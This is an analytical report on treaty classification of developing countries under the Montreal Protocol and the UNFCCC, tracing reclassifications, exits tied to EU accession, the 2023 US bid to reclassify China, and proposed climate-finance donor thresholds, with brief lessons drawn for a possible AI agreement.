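In the autumn of 1993 the Secretariat asked all nine governments whether they would use the ten-year grace period if they were reclassified. By 1 November only South Korea had replied. It argued that any developing country that entered the group should have the same rights and obligations as every other member. It said it would use the grace period, ask the fund to pay for its phase-out, and expect the parties to write off its contributions for any year in which it turned out to have qualified.

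The treaty text supported South Korea's position. Article 5 expressly allows a country to qualify after it has joined the protocol, and it gives every country in the group the same rights, including those that used to consume more.

At the working group in July 1994, some delegates wanted the newcomers to keep to the strict timetable and receive no money from the fund. This position fits the purpose of the grace period better than its wording. The delay was meant to give countries time to find substitutes and retool, and a country that had already cut its use to the limit under the strict timetable had shown that it could do so. But under this view, a country that had always used 0.29 kilograms per person could have continued until 2010, while a neighbour that had cut its use from 0.4 would have had to stop by 1996. Other delegates replied that the protocol allowed reclassification, and that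 countries which qualified should get the new deadlines and stop contributing.

The chairman drafted a compromise under which reclassified countries could use the rest of the grace period but were "encouraged not to do so". He also wanted to bar them from the fund's assistance. Several delegates objected that the treaty made these countries eligible for help, so he put the bar in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. He also bracketed whether these countries should still contribute. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Sixth Meeting of the Parties* (1994) passed this text on to the October meeting.

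### The settlement of October 1994

The parties settled the matter in Nairobi on 6 and 7 October 1994, in paragraphs 4 and 5 of Decision VI/5. As published by UNEP, the decision gives a reclassified country four things:

- It may use the remainder of the ten-year grace period. It does not get a fresh ten years, so its deadlines are the same as those of other Article 5 parties.
- The parties disregard its unpaid contributions, but only for years in which it counts as an Article 5 party.
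- It will receive no further requests to contribute to the fund.
- It may seek other assistance under the protocol's article on finance, which also covers technical cooperation.

In return, the parties urge such countries not to ask the fund for money for national programmes, which account for most of the cost. The draft had barred these requests outright. It had also advised against using the grace period, but that advice was removed.

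The newcomers were therefore entitled to the extra time and voluntarily gave up most of the money. This suited the contributors, because funding the newcomers could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the extra time cost almost nothing. The arrangement also let South Korea keep formally equal status within the group.

At the same meeting, South Korea publicly stated its side of the bargain. According to UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994), its delegate said the country was clearly eligible for the fund but would not use that right for national programmes from then on. He hoped this would leave more money for other developing countries and make it easier for developed countries' governments to defend their contributions at home. Eleven months earlier, his government had said it would use both the extra time to comply and the fund's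 money.

The report does not explain the change. South Korea may have concluded that fighting over $186 million for its factories would put its deadlines at risk, since some governments had wanted to deny it the deadlines as well as the money. A delegate from a contributing country told the meeting that some affluent developing countries should not count on the fund, and thanked those that had shown restraint. Another delegate was glad that the two sides had reconciled their views on reclassification.

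The fund was short of money at the time. Many delegates complained about unpaid contributions, and the Group of 77 warned that even full payment would not cover what its members needed. Poorer members of the bloc stood to gain if South Korea and Saudi Arabia did not also seek money from the fund.

The settlement rewarded non-payment because the parties wrote off outstanding contributions but did not mention refunds. Bahrain, which had paid nothing, no longer owed its $69,428, while Malta had paid its $28,052 on time and nothing in the decision entitled it to a refund. The sums were trivial, but a government that noticed the difference would have had a reason to pay late in future.

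Paragraph 5 does not apply to a country that the Secretariat had placed outside the group without complete data, if complete data later show that the placement was wrong. Such a country is an ordinary Article 5 party, and nobody has asked it to refrain from using the fund. The exception is fair to a country whose consumption the Secretariat overestimated, but it could help only countries that had not reported fully, such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Singapore, Cyprus and South Korea could not use it because they had reported consumption above the limit.

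### Poorer countries that stayed outside

While the parties were accommodating South Korea and the Gulf states, they refused similar treatment to much of eastern Europe. Russia, Poland and most of their neighbours were not on the 1989 list of developing countries, though a few countries in the region, such as Romania, were. The economies of those left off the list had since collapsed or shrunk badly, but they still faced the strict deadlines and owed contributions.

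Russia's delegate described the result at the July working group. The parties expected Russia to be the fund's fourth-largest contributor. Its assessed payments for 1991–96 equalled a quarter of what it would need to end its own use of the chemicals, and Russia doubted it could meet the deadlines even with full funding. It asked for special status until at least 1998. Poland's delegate supported the request and said the countries in transition had $32 million in unpaid contributions.

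In October the parties withdrew a draft decision on these countries because they could not agree on it. One delegate complained that the lists dated from 1989, and that it was hard to be fair without looking at what each country could do. He had a point, because Kuwait could get extra time since it was on the list and its consumption had fallen, while Russia could not, however poor it became, unless the parties first agreed to call it a developing country. The UNEP secretariat suggested sending these countries to the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund with its own eligibility rules, which could help pay for the phase-out but could not change anyone's deadline.

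### When each country entered and what it took from the fund

The dates for Bahrain, Malta and Brunei are clear. The parties set Bahrain's and Malta's at 1991, and UNEP's *Decision IX/33*, adopted in 1997, moved Brunei into the group from 1 January 1995. Brunei's revised figures for 1994 were below the limit, but the rule on corrected data excluded them. The parties used its 1995 figures instead, which delayed its entry by one year.

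UNEP's *Decisions on definitions and classification*, an index that runs to 2013, contains no separate ruling that admits South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Cyprus. None was needed because the parties had already agreed in Bangkok that new data would be enough.

The dates can still be narrowed down. All six were outside the group in November 1993 and had to qualify before 1 January 1999. If they kept to the strict timetable, their consumption would have been low enough by 1996 at the latest. South Korea described itself as eligible for the fund in October 1994, so it had probably qualified on its 1993 figures. Cyprus gave up the status in 2005, so it must have joined the group before then.

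TEAP counts 144 Article 5 parties that have received support from the fund since 1991, which is nearly the whole group. South Korea, Singapore and the UAE appear to be the main exceptions and seem to have paid for their own national phase-outs. The fund has, however, helped to pay for plans to phase out HCFCs in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

Those five states took the money without breaking the 1994 settlement. Qatar and Oman joined the protocol after it, so the request not to ask for money probably never applied to them. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia may have been able to use the exception for missing data. The request did cover Bahrain, which had originally been outside the group on its own figures, but countries were only "urged" not to ask, so Bahrain still could. Each government decided for itself whether to hold back, and income does not explain which ones did, since Qatar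 and Kuwait were richer per person than South Korea throughout the 1990s.

### Why they are still in the group

South Korea and Singapore are still Article 5 parties, although both are known for not taking the fund's money. FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82*, which reproduces a United States regulation, lists both of them and all six Gulf states as Article 5 parties as of March 2014. By 2013 the parties had removed five countries from the group, each at its own request, and neither South Korea nor Singapore was among them. Both have since accepted limits on HFCs on the developing countries' schedule. South Korea ratified the amendment that contains those limits in January 2023, according to its UNEP country profile.

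TEAP's May 2026 report still lists Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the Article 5 parties on the slower of two HFC schedules, together with India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan.

These countries no longer face any test they could fail. The consumption test closed for them in 1999, and repeating it now would achieve nothing because it measures CFCs and halons, which almost nobody consumes any more. Even Norway and the United States would pass. The other condition is that the country be "developing", and the parties decided in 1992 not to adopt criteria for that, so further growth in South Korea's income would not affect either condition.

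The status is still worth keeping because each new schedule of controls has given the group later deadlines. Developed countries had to phase out nearly all HCFCs by 2020, while Article 5 parties have until 2030 to cut theirs by 97.5%. A country that left the group in 2005, for example, would have lost the later deadlines for HCFCs, and one that left today would lose those for HFCs. A country that left would also have to start paying into the fund, while staying requires no application or payment.

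The other parties have had little reason to press the matter. South Korea had given up its claim to the largest sums, and on Prather's figures the extra pollution was slight. The contributors mainly lose the payments that these countries would make outside the group. At their 1993 shares, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the UAE and Bahrain would owe about $14 million of the $525.6 million in new money that the parties approved for 2024–26. The true figure would be higher, because South Korea's share of the world economy has grown since 1993 and Qatar and Oman would also owe something. Even several times that amount, divided among all the contributors, would save each little.

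## How countries leave the Montreal Protocol's developing-country group

Since the consumption test ended in 1999, a country has in practice been able to leave the Article 5 group only by coming off the parties' list of developing countries. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia have done so, and UNEP's index of classification decisions lists each removal as a request by the country. The only attempt to remove a country that had not asked to leave was a United States proposal on China in 2023, which did not get past a dispute over the agenda.

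### Five exits by request

Slovenia was the first country to leave the group, at the parties' December 2000 meeting in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Twelfth Meeting Of The Parties* (2001) records that a Secretariat official mentioned Slovenia's request while delegates were settling the agenda, and that they added an item for it. They agreed to it the same day, along with Kyrgyzstan's request to join the group, according to the *Daily report for 11 December 2000* (2000) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental talks. Neither account mentions a reason or any debate.

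The formal text is just as brief. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XII/12*, the parties noted Slovenia's request, approved it without giving a reason, and noted that Slovenia would take on the obligations of a party outside Article 5. They used nearly the same words, again without giving a reason, for Malta in *Decision XVI/40*, Cyprus in *Decision XVII/2*, Romania in *Decision XIX/19* and Croatia in *Decision XXV/16*.

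The United Nations treaty database InforMEA lists exact dates for four of the decisions, in *Decision XII/12* (2000) and in the entries for Malta (2004), Cyprus (2005) and Croatia (2013). The parties approved Romania's request at their September 2007 meeting.

| Country | Parties approved its exit | Joined the EU | Start of non-Article 5 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 14 December 2000 | 1 May 2004 | No date in the decision |
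| Malta | 26 November 2004 | 1 May 2004 | No date in the decision |
| Cyprus | 16 December 2005 | 1 May 2004 | For 2005 onwards |
| Romania | September 2007 | 1 January 2007 | 1 January 2008 |
| Croatia | 25 October 2013 | 1 July 2013 | For 2014 onwards |

The parties allowed little time for adjustment. Slovenia immediately came under a CFC ban that had bound the richer countries since 1996. Cyprus's new duties covered the whole of 2005, although only two weeks of the year were left. A government would be unlikely to ask for such terms unless it had already made the cuts or was about to make them for another reason.

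### EU membership explains the exits better than income

That other reason was probably the European Union. Every Article 5 party that has joined the EU has left the group, and no other country has. Malta, Romania and Croatia left within nine months of joining the EU, and Cyprus within twenty. Slovenia left more than three years before it joined, but it had been negotiating membership since 1998, which meant bringing its laws into line with the EU's.

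Income explains the exits much less well. If wealth had driven them, Singapore, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE should have left the group before any of these five countries. Romania should have stayed, since its income per person in 2007 was roughly a third of South Korea's and a fifth of Singapore's.

Joining the EU removes most of the benefits of developing-country status. EU rules on ozone-depleting substances apply in every member state, whatever its group under the protocol, and are generally stricter than the protocol. An EU member that kept using CFCs until 2010, the deadline for developing countries, would normally have broken EU law. The EU also reports its members' consumption as a single total, so UNEP's page on Malta has no separate consumption figures for the country. A new member kept only its eligibility for money from the Multilateral Fund and its exemption from contributing to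 it. The exemption was worth little to a country as small as Malta.

Cyprus did explain a similar move under the climate convention. In a letter circulated by the UNFCCC secretariat (2011), Cyprus and the EU proposed adding Cyprus to Annex I, the convention's list of countries with stronger duties. They said that EU membership had changed Cyprus's political circumstances and that it should have the same legal footing as the other members on the list. They pointed to Malta, which had already made the same move. Cyprus probably had similar reasons for leaving the Montreal Protocol's developing-country group six years earlier.

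Five cases are a small sample, and income has some bearing, since a very poor country would struggle to qualify for the EU. If EU accession explains the departures, Montenegro and Albania, both Article 5 parties negotiating EU membership, should ask to leave the group soon after joining the EU. South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states have no comparable reason to ask.

### The Senate's condition of 2022

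The attempt to remove China began in the US Senate during consideration of the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to cut HFCs. The amendment gives China the later deadlines set for developing countries, and China can apply to the Multilateral Fund, whose largest contributor is the United States. In September 2022 two Republican senators, Dan Sullivan and Mike Lee, proposed a condition requiring the State Department to ask for China's reclassification as a developed country. The Senate accepted the condition by 96 votes to 0 and approved the amendment by 69 to 27, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US advocacy group that had campaigned against ratification.

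The condition was easy to vote for. It let opponents of the amendment show that they had challenged China. Supporters gave up nothing, because the condition only required the State Department to ask, and the amendment would bind the United States whatever the other parties replied.

The State Department had shown no wish to raise the matter. At a Senate hearing that April, John Thompson, a department official, said he did not believe the status gave China a real competitive advantage. He expected American-made substitutes to make HFCs obsolete. The institute replies that China would not defend the status so firmly if it were worth so little. This is a reasonable inference, but China may be defending its position in the climate talks, where the costs are far larger, rather than its HFC deadlines. A concession in the ozone regime would weaken that position.

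Congress went further in December 2023, using its annual defence act to direct the State Department to seek the same change in other treaties. The institute doubted that asking would achieve anything. It preferred a bill from Senator John Barrasso that would have withheld US money from the Multilateral Fund and the climate convention until China lost its developing-country status. The bill did not become law.

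### The dispute in Nairobi

The United States put its proposal on the provisional agenda for the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023), China objected as soon as the meeting opened and asked the parties to delete the item under Rule 12 of their rules of procedure. Its delegate called the proposal an attempt to politicise the protocol, said it was inconsistent with the protocol's principles, and warned that it undermined trust built over 36 years.

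The US delegate answered that his government had submitted the item properly under Rule 9 and that blocking it on procedural grounds would set a bad precedent. He also said that China had become one of the world's largest economies and that the parties had reclassified countries before.

His appeal to earlier decisions was weak. The parties had taken countries off the list only when those countries asked. In 1993 they had also ruled that South Korea, Singapore and others were outside the group, but they did so by applying the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, which nobody in Nairobi suggested that China exceeded. The size of an economy has never been part of Article 5. But the parties have never defined "developing", so the US was entitled to argue that the word no longer fitted China.

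Seven other developing countries spoke against the proposal, as did Russia, which is not in the group. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that countries should nominate themselves for reclassification. Venezuela also appealed to sovereignty, Cuba worried about the precedent, and the Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking". Kuwait wanted the parties to consider more than economic growth. Bahrain said that the parties had based all their decisions on consumption rates, which overlooks the five voluntary exits. Kuwait and Bahrain also had a stake in the outcome, because a precedent based on wealth would soon affect them.

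Australia and Canada supported keeping the item only on procedural grounds. Japan came closest to the US position on substance, saying the financial mechanism should take account of changes in countries' economic standing. The Bulletin records no other government arguing that China should take on a developed country's duties.

The Dutch co-chair, Ralph Brieskorn, proposed leaving the item on the agenda in brackets, with a footnote marking it as awaiting informal consultations, and delegates agreed. The US could tell the Senate that it had made the request, while China had kept the request out of formal negotiation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) lists a record $965 million budget for the Multilateral Fund among the meeting's decisions, but no decision on China's status.

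There is no known attempt to revive the proposal as of December 2026. *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among the main decisions of the 2024 meeting or the agenda items for November 2025. The classification question before the 2025 meeting was whether the State of Palestine should enter the group. The US and Israel repeated their reservations, and the parties postponed the matter to 2026 at the Palestinian delegation's request.

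### What EU governments told each other

In internal emails between August and October 2023, EU governments expressed more sympathy for the American complaint than any of them did in Nairobi. Several thought China should carry more of the cost. Only the Czech Republic said it was ready to co-sponsor the proposal.

Germany made the most detailed objections to the US proposal to reclassify China. Countries had previously changed groups only at their own request, so the proposal would set a precedent for one country to demand another's reclassification. Germany also objected to singling out China. Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had all become too rich for the OECD's list of aid recipients, which still included China, yet they remained Article 5 parties and the US had no plan to reclassify them. Germany suspected that the proposal was meant to satisfy the US Senate. It preferred that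 the EU abstain, though it accepted that in the long run countries should take on responsibility in proportion to their economic and political weight.

The objection about unequal treatment is a good argument against removing China alone, but not a good one for leaving the group unchanged. Poland instead welcomed the US initiative and wanted a wider review, because a group of Article 5 parties no longer counted as developing on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

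On Poland's measure, the Human Development Index, China scored 0.768 in the edition published in 2022, below the 0.8 at which the United Nations calls development "very high". South Korea, Singapore and all six Gulf states scored above 0.8, so a review using that threshold would have removed those eight countries from the group but not China.

Other governments worried about how China, by far the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals, might respond. Finland pointed out that China had recently agreed to tighter laws and monitoring after scientists traced illegal CFC-11 emissions to the country, and feared that a dispute over its status would put these measures at risk.

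The timetable was another problem. As Sweden understood it, the US wanted China to follow the full developed-country rules from 1 January 2025. China's required cut in HCFCs would then have risen from 67.5% to 100%, and its HFC limit would have gone from a freeze to a 40% cut. On the developing countries' main schedule, the HFC cut reaches 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2040, so China would have had little more than a year to make an HFC cut it otherwise had well over a decade to make.

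Poland therefore suggested separating the money from the deadlines. Reclassified countries would lose financial help for cutting HFCs but keep the dates agreed in Kigali. Finland suggested something similar but would have kept some funding for activities that support information sharing. France and Germany preferred an informal arrangement in which China would stay in the group but not ask for money, as some Gulf states had done. Germany wrote that China was already forgoing some of the fund's support.

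An informal promise to stop asking for money is close to the deal the parties made with South Korea in 1994. Such a promise lasts only as long as the government wants to keep it, and it does not make the country a contributor.

### What consensus does to an exit rule

Germany noted in the emails that the parties had always taken their decisions by consensus. If that practice holds, a country can veto its own removal, so any exit that requires a decision also requires that country's consent, even though the treaty doesn't say so. Slovenia's request could pass in a morning because no party objected, while the proposal on China stalled at the agenda stage.

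Removing the veto of the country concerned would not have changed the result, because eight other countries also objected. The US would also have had difficulty winning a vote. If all 198 parties voted and a two-thirds majority were required, it would have needed 132 votes. Only about 50 parties are outside the developing-country group, so some 80 members of the group would have had to support a power that others could later use against them. The Czech Republic thought that poorer countries might welcome reclassification because it could leave more money for them, but The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau, two of the poorest countries at the meeting, both spoke against it.

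Because the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide by consensus, a country on the developing-country list stays there when they fail to agree. An AI agreement could reverse this by making developing-country status expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. A rich country would then need every party's agreement to keep its grace period, but so would a poor one, and a single hostile government could block the poor country's renewal. To prevent that, the agreement could renew the status automatically for countries below a set threshold and require a decision only for those above it.

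## The climate convention's fixed lists of countries

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) lists the countries with stronger duties in Annex I and Annex II, and every other party has lighter duties. Its text requires the approval of the country concerned for any change to the lists, which gives developing countries a firmer veto over changes to their own status than the Montreal Protocol's habit of consensus does.

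### Who is on the lists and what they owe

Annex I had 36 entries in 1992: the 24 members of the OECD, the European Economic Community, and 11 countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that were moving to market economies. Annex II had only the OECD members and the Community. Parties in neither annex are called non-Annex I countries.

Every party has to count its emissions and draw up a national climate programme. Annex I parties must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community's decision approving the convention describes this as a commitment to take measures. Because the 1990 level was only an aim, a country that missed it did not break a binding limit.

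Annex II parties must also pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra cost of those countries' climate measures, and help vulnerable countries pay for adaptation. The convention states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether they receive this money and the promised technology.

The convention sets a grace period only for first reports. Annex I parties had six months to submit theirs, other parties had three years, and the least developed countries could choose their own date. The exemption from limiting emissions has no end date.

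Neither annex is based on an income or emissions threshold. Annex II matched the OECD's 1992 membership exactly, and the OECD does not admit countries by income. Turkey, as a member, had to help pay for other countries' climate measures, while Singapore, a non-member with at least five times Turkey's income per person, could ask for help. A year earlier, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had accepted Turkey as a developing country. Romania was also a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but an Annex I country under the climate convention.

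Like the ozone negotiators, the climate negotiators borrowed an existing membership list, but they took theirs from an organization of mostly rich countries instead of the Group of 77. The choice mattered most to countries on neither list, such as Georgia and Armenia, which had to apply for easier terms under the Montreal Protocol but got them automatically under the climate convention.

### Amendment, review and voluntary notice

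Any party can propose an amendment to an annex. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the amendment by a three-quarters majority. According to UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998), an adopted amendment takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice, except for any party that rejects it in writing within that time. An outvoted country could therefore still reject its own listing.

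Article 4(2)(f) required the parties to review the lists by 31 December 1998 and consider amendments "with the approval of the Party concerned". The parties made their changes at the Kyoto conference in December 1997. According to UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*, they deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, and added Croatia, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had all given their approval.

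Four of the six were successors to Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia, and the other two were tiny, rich European states. None was a developing country that had grown rich. No party rejected the amendments, and they took effect on 13 August 1998. Shortly before the November conference that was to complete the review, the secretariat reported that no other country had asked to join either annex. The conference added no countries, and the convention did not schedule another review.

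Under Article 4(2)(g), a country can take on Annex I's duties without an amendment by notifying the United Nations, at any time, that it intends to be bound by the duty to limit emissions. Other parties do not have to agree, but the country is not added to the list.

### How Kyoto raised the cost of being listed

In 1995, the parties agreed that the treaty they were about to negotiate would contain no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. That treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, used Annex I, which had been drawn up for a non-binding aim, as the basis for binding emission limits for 2008–12. It set these limits in a separate list, Annex B, and they ranged from 8% below 1990 levels for the European Community to 10% above for Iceland. Annex B covered everyone in Annex I except Turkey and Belarus, which had not yet joined the convention.

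Countries outside Annex I could also earn money by hosting projects that cut emissions, for example by destroying industrial gases, and selling the resulting credits to countries with Kyoto limits. South Korea became one of the largest sellers, after China and India, and would have lost this business by joining Annex I.

An early draft of the Kyoto Protocol would have let developing countries volunteer for an emissions limit while staying outside Annex I. China, India and others objected, partly because they feared that voluntary limits would soon become compulsory, and the chairman dropped the article on the last night in Kyoto. The following year, Argentina offered to take a limit without joining Annex I, but the treaty provided no way to do so.

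Joining Annex B was even harder. An amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, so a party that did nothing counted against it. The other parties approved a limit for Belarus in 2006, but too few of them ever ratified it. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, attributes the mixed record of countries that tried to change annexes to onerous procedures and contentious politics, among other things. She argues for relaxing the Annex B procedure despite the environmental concerns. For example, a country whose emissions had collapsed since 1990 could ask for a generous limit and sell the surplus. That risk justifies checking the proposed limit, but hardly justifies requiring scores of parliaments to approve it.

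### Turkey, Kazakhstan, Malta and Cyprus

Turkey refused to join the convention while it was listed in both Annex I and Annex II. In Marrakesh in November 2001, the parties agreed to delete it from Annex II, and the change took effect on 28 June 2002. Turkey stayed in Annex I, but the decision invited the parties to recognise special circumstances that put it in a different situation from the other Annex I countries. It joined the convention in May 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, without a binding emission limit. Because it was no longer in Annex II, Turkey had no duty to fund developing countries, but its place in Annex I made it hard to claim that funding for itself.

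Turkey later asked to leave Annex I as well, but the other parties could not agree. It dropped the request in 2021, the year it ratified the Paris Agreement, and declared that it was ratifying as a developing country. Before it ratified, the World Bank, Germany and France had arranged a side deal for about $3 billion in financing, which Turkey's formal status had made hard to obtain.

Kazakhstan, by contrast, asked to join Annex I in 1999. The parties did not reach agreement, so in March 2000 it gave notice under Article 4(2)(g). The Kyoto Protocol's definition of an Annex I party includes countries that have given this notice. The parties therefore accepted in 2001 that Kazakhstan would count as an Annex I country under the protocol once it ratified, while remaining outside Annex I under the convention.

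Kazakhstan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in June 2009, too late to get a limit for 2008–12. A 2012 amendment gave it a limit of 5% below 1990 levels for 2013–20, but didn't enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Kazakhstan had volunteered for a limit for two decades, but none came into force in time to affect its emissions. Its motives were probably mixed, since its emissions had fallen steeply after the Soviet Union broke up and a limit based on 1990 might have left it with allowances to sell.

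Malta and Cyprus moved to Annex I because they had joined the EU, which was also why they changed category in the ozone regime. The parties agreed to add Malta in December 2009, with effect from 26 October 2010, and Cyprus in December 2011, with effect from 9 January 2013. Neither joined Annex II, so they did not take on the convention's duty to pay. They had no Kyoto limits for 2008–12 and shared the EU's 20% cut for 2013–20.

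### Why South Korea, Mexico, Singapore and the Gulf states stayed out

Annex II lists countries by name rather than referring to "members of the OECD", so later changes in OECD membership had no effect. If it had used that phrase, Mexico would have had to start paying after it joined in 1994, and South Korea after it joined in 1996. Six OECD members are now outside Annex I: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico and South Korea.

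South Korea's emissions rose to about two and a half times their 1990 level by 2018, and Qatar's emissions per person are among the highest in the world. But no level of income or emissions automatically moves a country to another list. A government had to ask to be moved, and after 1997 that meant negotiating a binding limit and giving up the sale of credits. It could also expect other developing countries to resent the precedent. South Korea and Singapore had kept easier terms in the ozone regime, where far less money was at stake.

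EU climate law already bound Malta and Cyprus, but the Gulf states had no similar outside commitment, and their economies depended on selling the fuels that the convention was meant to curb. Mexico had a better case than the others for staying out of Annex I because it was much poorer.

South Korea, Mexico and Singapore stayed out of Annex I but still announced voluntary targets to cut their 2020 emissions below the level they forecast without further action. Such a target allows total emissions to rise if the forecast is high enough, and each government makes its own forecast.

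### What Paris changed and what it left alone

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention the annexes. Every party must submit a national target of its own choosing and update it every five years. South Korea, still outside Annex I, has pledged to cut its emissions 40% below their 2018 level by 2030. The agreement requires countries to submit targets but not to meet them, which made it much easier to give them all the same basic duty.

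The Paris Agreement still uses the words "developed" and "developing" without defining them. Developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. A nearly final draft used "shall" instead of "should". The United States objected because a binding duty might have required the Senate's approval, and the secretariat presented the change to "should" as a technical correction.

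The reporting rules have changed more than the vocabulary has. Developing countries can use simpler methods where they lack capacity, but they have to identify the rule they cannot meet, explain why, and estimate when they will meet it. Each country still decides for itself whether it qualifies, but its claim is much narrower than a claim to be developing in general, and others can check whether it meets the rule by the date it gave. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for its reporting duties.

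The Paris Agreement kept the old division between countries almost intact for finance. *Towards a political compromise on the contributor base question within the NCQG* (Grimm, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024) explains that Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide finance "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention" and only encourages others to do so voluntarily. Those existing obligations apply to the countries listed in Annex II. No country has been added to that list since 1992, and only Turkey has been removed, so it still largely determines which countries must provide finance.

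### The thresholds that Switzerland and Canada proposed

The argument over Annex II became urgent in 2024, when governments had to replace an earlier goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance. Developed countries wanted richer developing countries to share the cost. Switzerland had spent months collecting possible indicators for deciding who should contribute. In an early paper, it mentioned total income, emissions, public investment abroad and having a space programme, a criterion India would have met.

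In August 2024, Switzerland and Canada each proposed exact thresholds. Both used gross national income per person at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. A country would have had to meet only one of the four tests below.

| Test | Emissions | Income per person | Countries it would have added, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss size test | Among the ten largest current emitters | More than $22,000 | Russia, Saudi Arabia, possibly China |
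| Swiss historical test | At least 250 tonnes per person, past and current | More than $40,000 | Bahrain, Czechia, Israel, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE |
| Canadian size test | Among the ten largest cumulative emitters | $20,000 | China, Russia |
| Canadian income test | None | More than $52,000 | Qatar, Singapore, UAE, possibly Saudi Arabia and South Korea |

Climate Home News' *Switzerland and Canada propose ways to expand climate finance donors* lists most of the countries discussed here as possible new donors. Russia, Poland and Czechia are candidates because they are in Annex I but not in Annex II. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Iran were too poor to meet the Swiss size test. Adding South Korea would have been awkward for Switzerland because both belong to a small negotiating group in the climate talks that also includes Mexico.

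Switzerland's proposal did not specify whether to count income in current dollars or in constant 2021 dollars, which remove the effect of later inflation. Climate Home News found that China was above $22,000 in current dollars and below it in constant dollars. A fixed threshold in current dollars would also fall in real terms every year, so countries would eventually cross it without becoming any richer.

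Switzerland did not give a starting year for past emissions either, so Climate Home News assumed 1990. For South Korea's 52 million people, 250 tonnes each comes to about 13 billion tonnes, and the country has emitted that much since 1990. For China's 1.4 billion people, it comes to about 350 billion tonnes, more than six times what the whole world now emits in a year. The historical test could therefore cover rich countries of any size but was unlikely to cover China, which the size test did cover.

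Felix Wertli, Switzerland's lead negotiator, told Climate Home News that countries could move in or out as their economies and climate policies changed. The size test allows this, though a country's rank also depends on what others emit. Moving out is much harder under the historical test because cumulative emissions almost never fall. A country could get back below 250 tonnes per person only if its population grew faster than its cumulative emissions.

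Canada argued that the size of the goal depended on how many countries paid, and that expectations of countries should change with their circumstances. It wanted to exempt vulnerable countries and those with little capacity. By October, an annex to the draft text listed the thresholds, all in square brackets, and possible exemptions. The exemptions in UNFCCC's *Ad hoc work programme on the new collective quantified goal* (2024) cover poor countries at risk of debt distress, fragile or conflict-affected states, and least developed countries or small island states scoring below 0.9 on the Human Development Index. Grimm and colleagues trace similar exemptions to Australia. Singapore counts as a small island state but scores well above 0.9, so it would still have had to pay.

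### Objections from both directions

Many developing countries refused to discuss the thresholds. Diego Pacheco, a Bolivian negotiator who spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc, said the question was far outside the mandate of the talks, according to Daily Excelsior's *Developed countries push to expand contributor base for new climate finance goal*. In June, China's negotiator had told other governments that his country had "no intention to make your number look good". Avantika Goswami of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that developed countries had a moral duty to pay because of their high emissions over the past century.

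The historical argument is strong for India, which none of the proposals would have added. It is weaker for Qatar or South Korea, because both exceeded the threshold in the Swiss test of past emissions. But a fairer formula would probably not have persuaded them. Pieter Pauw, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Climate Home News that developing countries feared setting a precedent that would bring more duties later. He pointed out that China and Saudi Arabia had been more willing to pay into development funds outside the climate talks.

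The design of the tests also drew criticism. Bertha Argueta of the environmental group Germanwatch told Swissinfo that thresholds would avoid reopening the negotiations every few years, but she questioned Switzerland's intentions. She said many other methods count emissions per person and would leave China out. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, instead criticized per-person thresholds because they can excuse a very populous country with huge total emissions and income. It estimated China's fair share of climate finance at about 20%, using one formula that takes population into account.

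These critics disagree mainly about whether to count a country's total or its average per person. A payment rule can avoid the choice by using income per person to decide who pays and total income to decide how much. The Swiss and Canadian proposals specified only who should pay, not each country's share, so governments above the thresholds could not have known how much they were agreeing to pay.

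Pauw and his co-authors suggested a category of "net recipients" for countries that pay something but can still receive money. This category would have let a country start contributing without giving up its developing-country status.

### The text adopted in Baku

The conference in Baku in November 2024 adopted none of the thresholds. Its decision, *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (UNFCCC, 2024), sets a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and affirms that neither provision affects any party's "development or recipient status".

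The decision allows climate finance that countries such as China provide through multilateral development banks to count towards the goal (Fortune, 2024). Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, welcomed this as a voluntary expansion of the group of contributors. Developed countries can therefore report a larger total without China having to accept any obligation.

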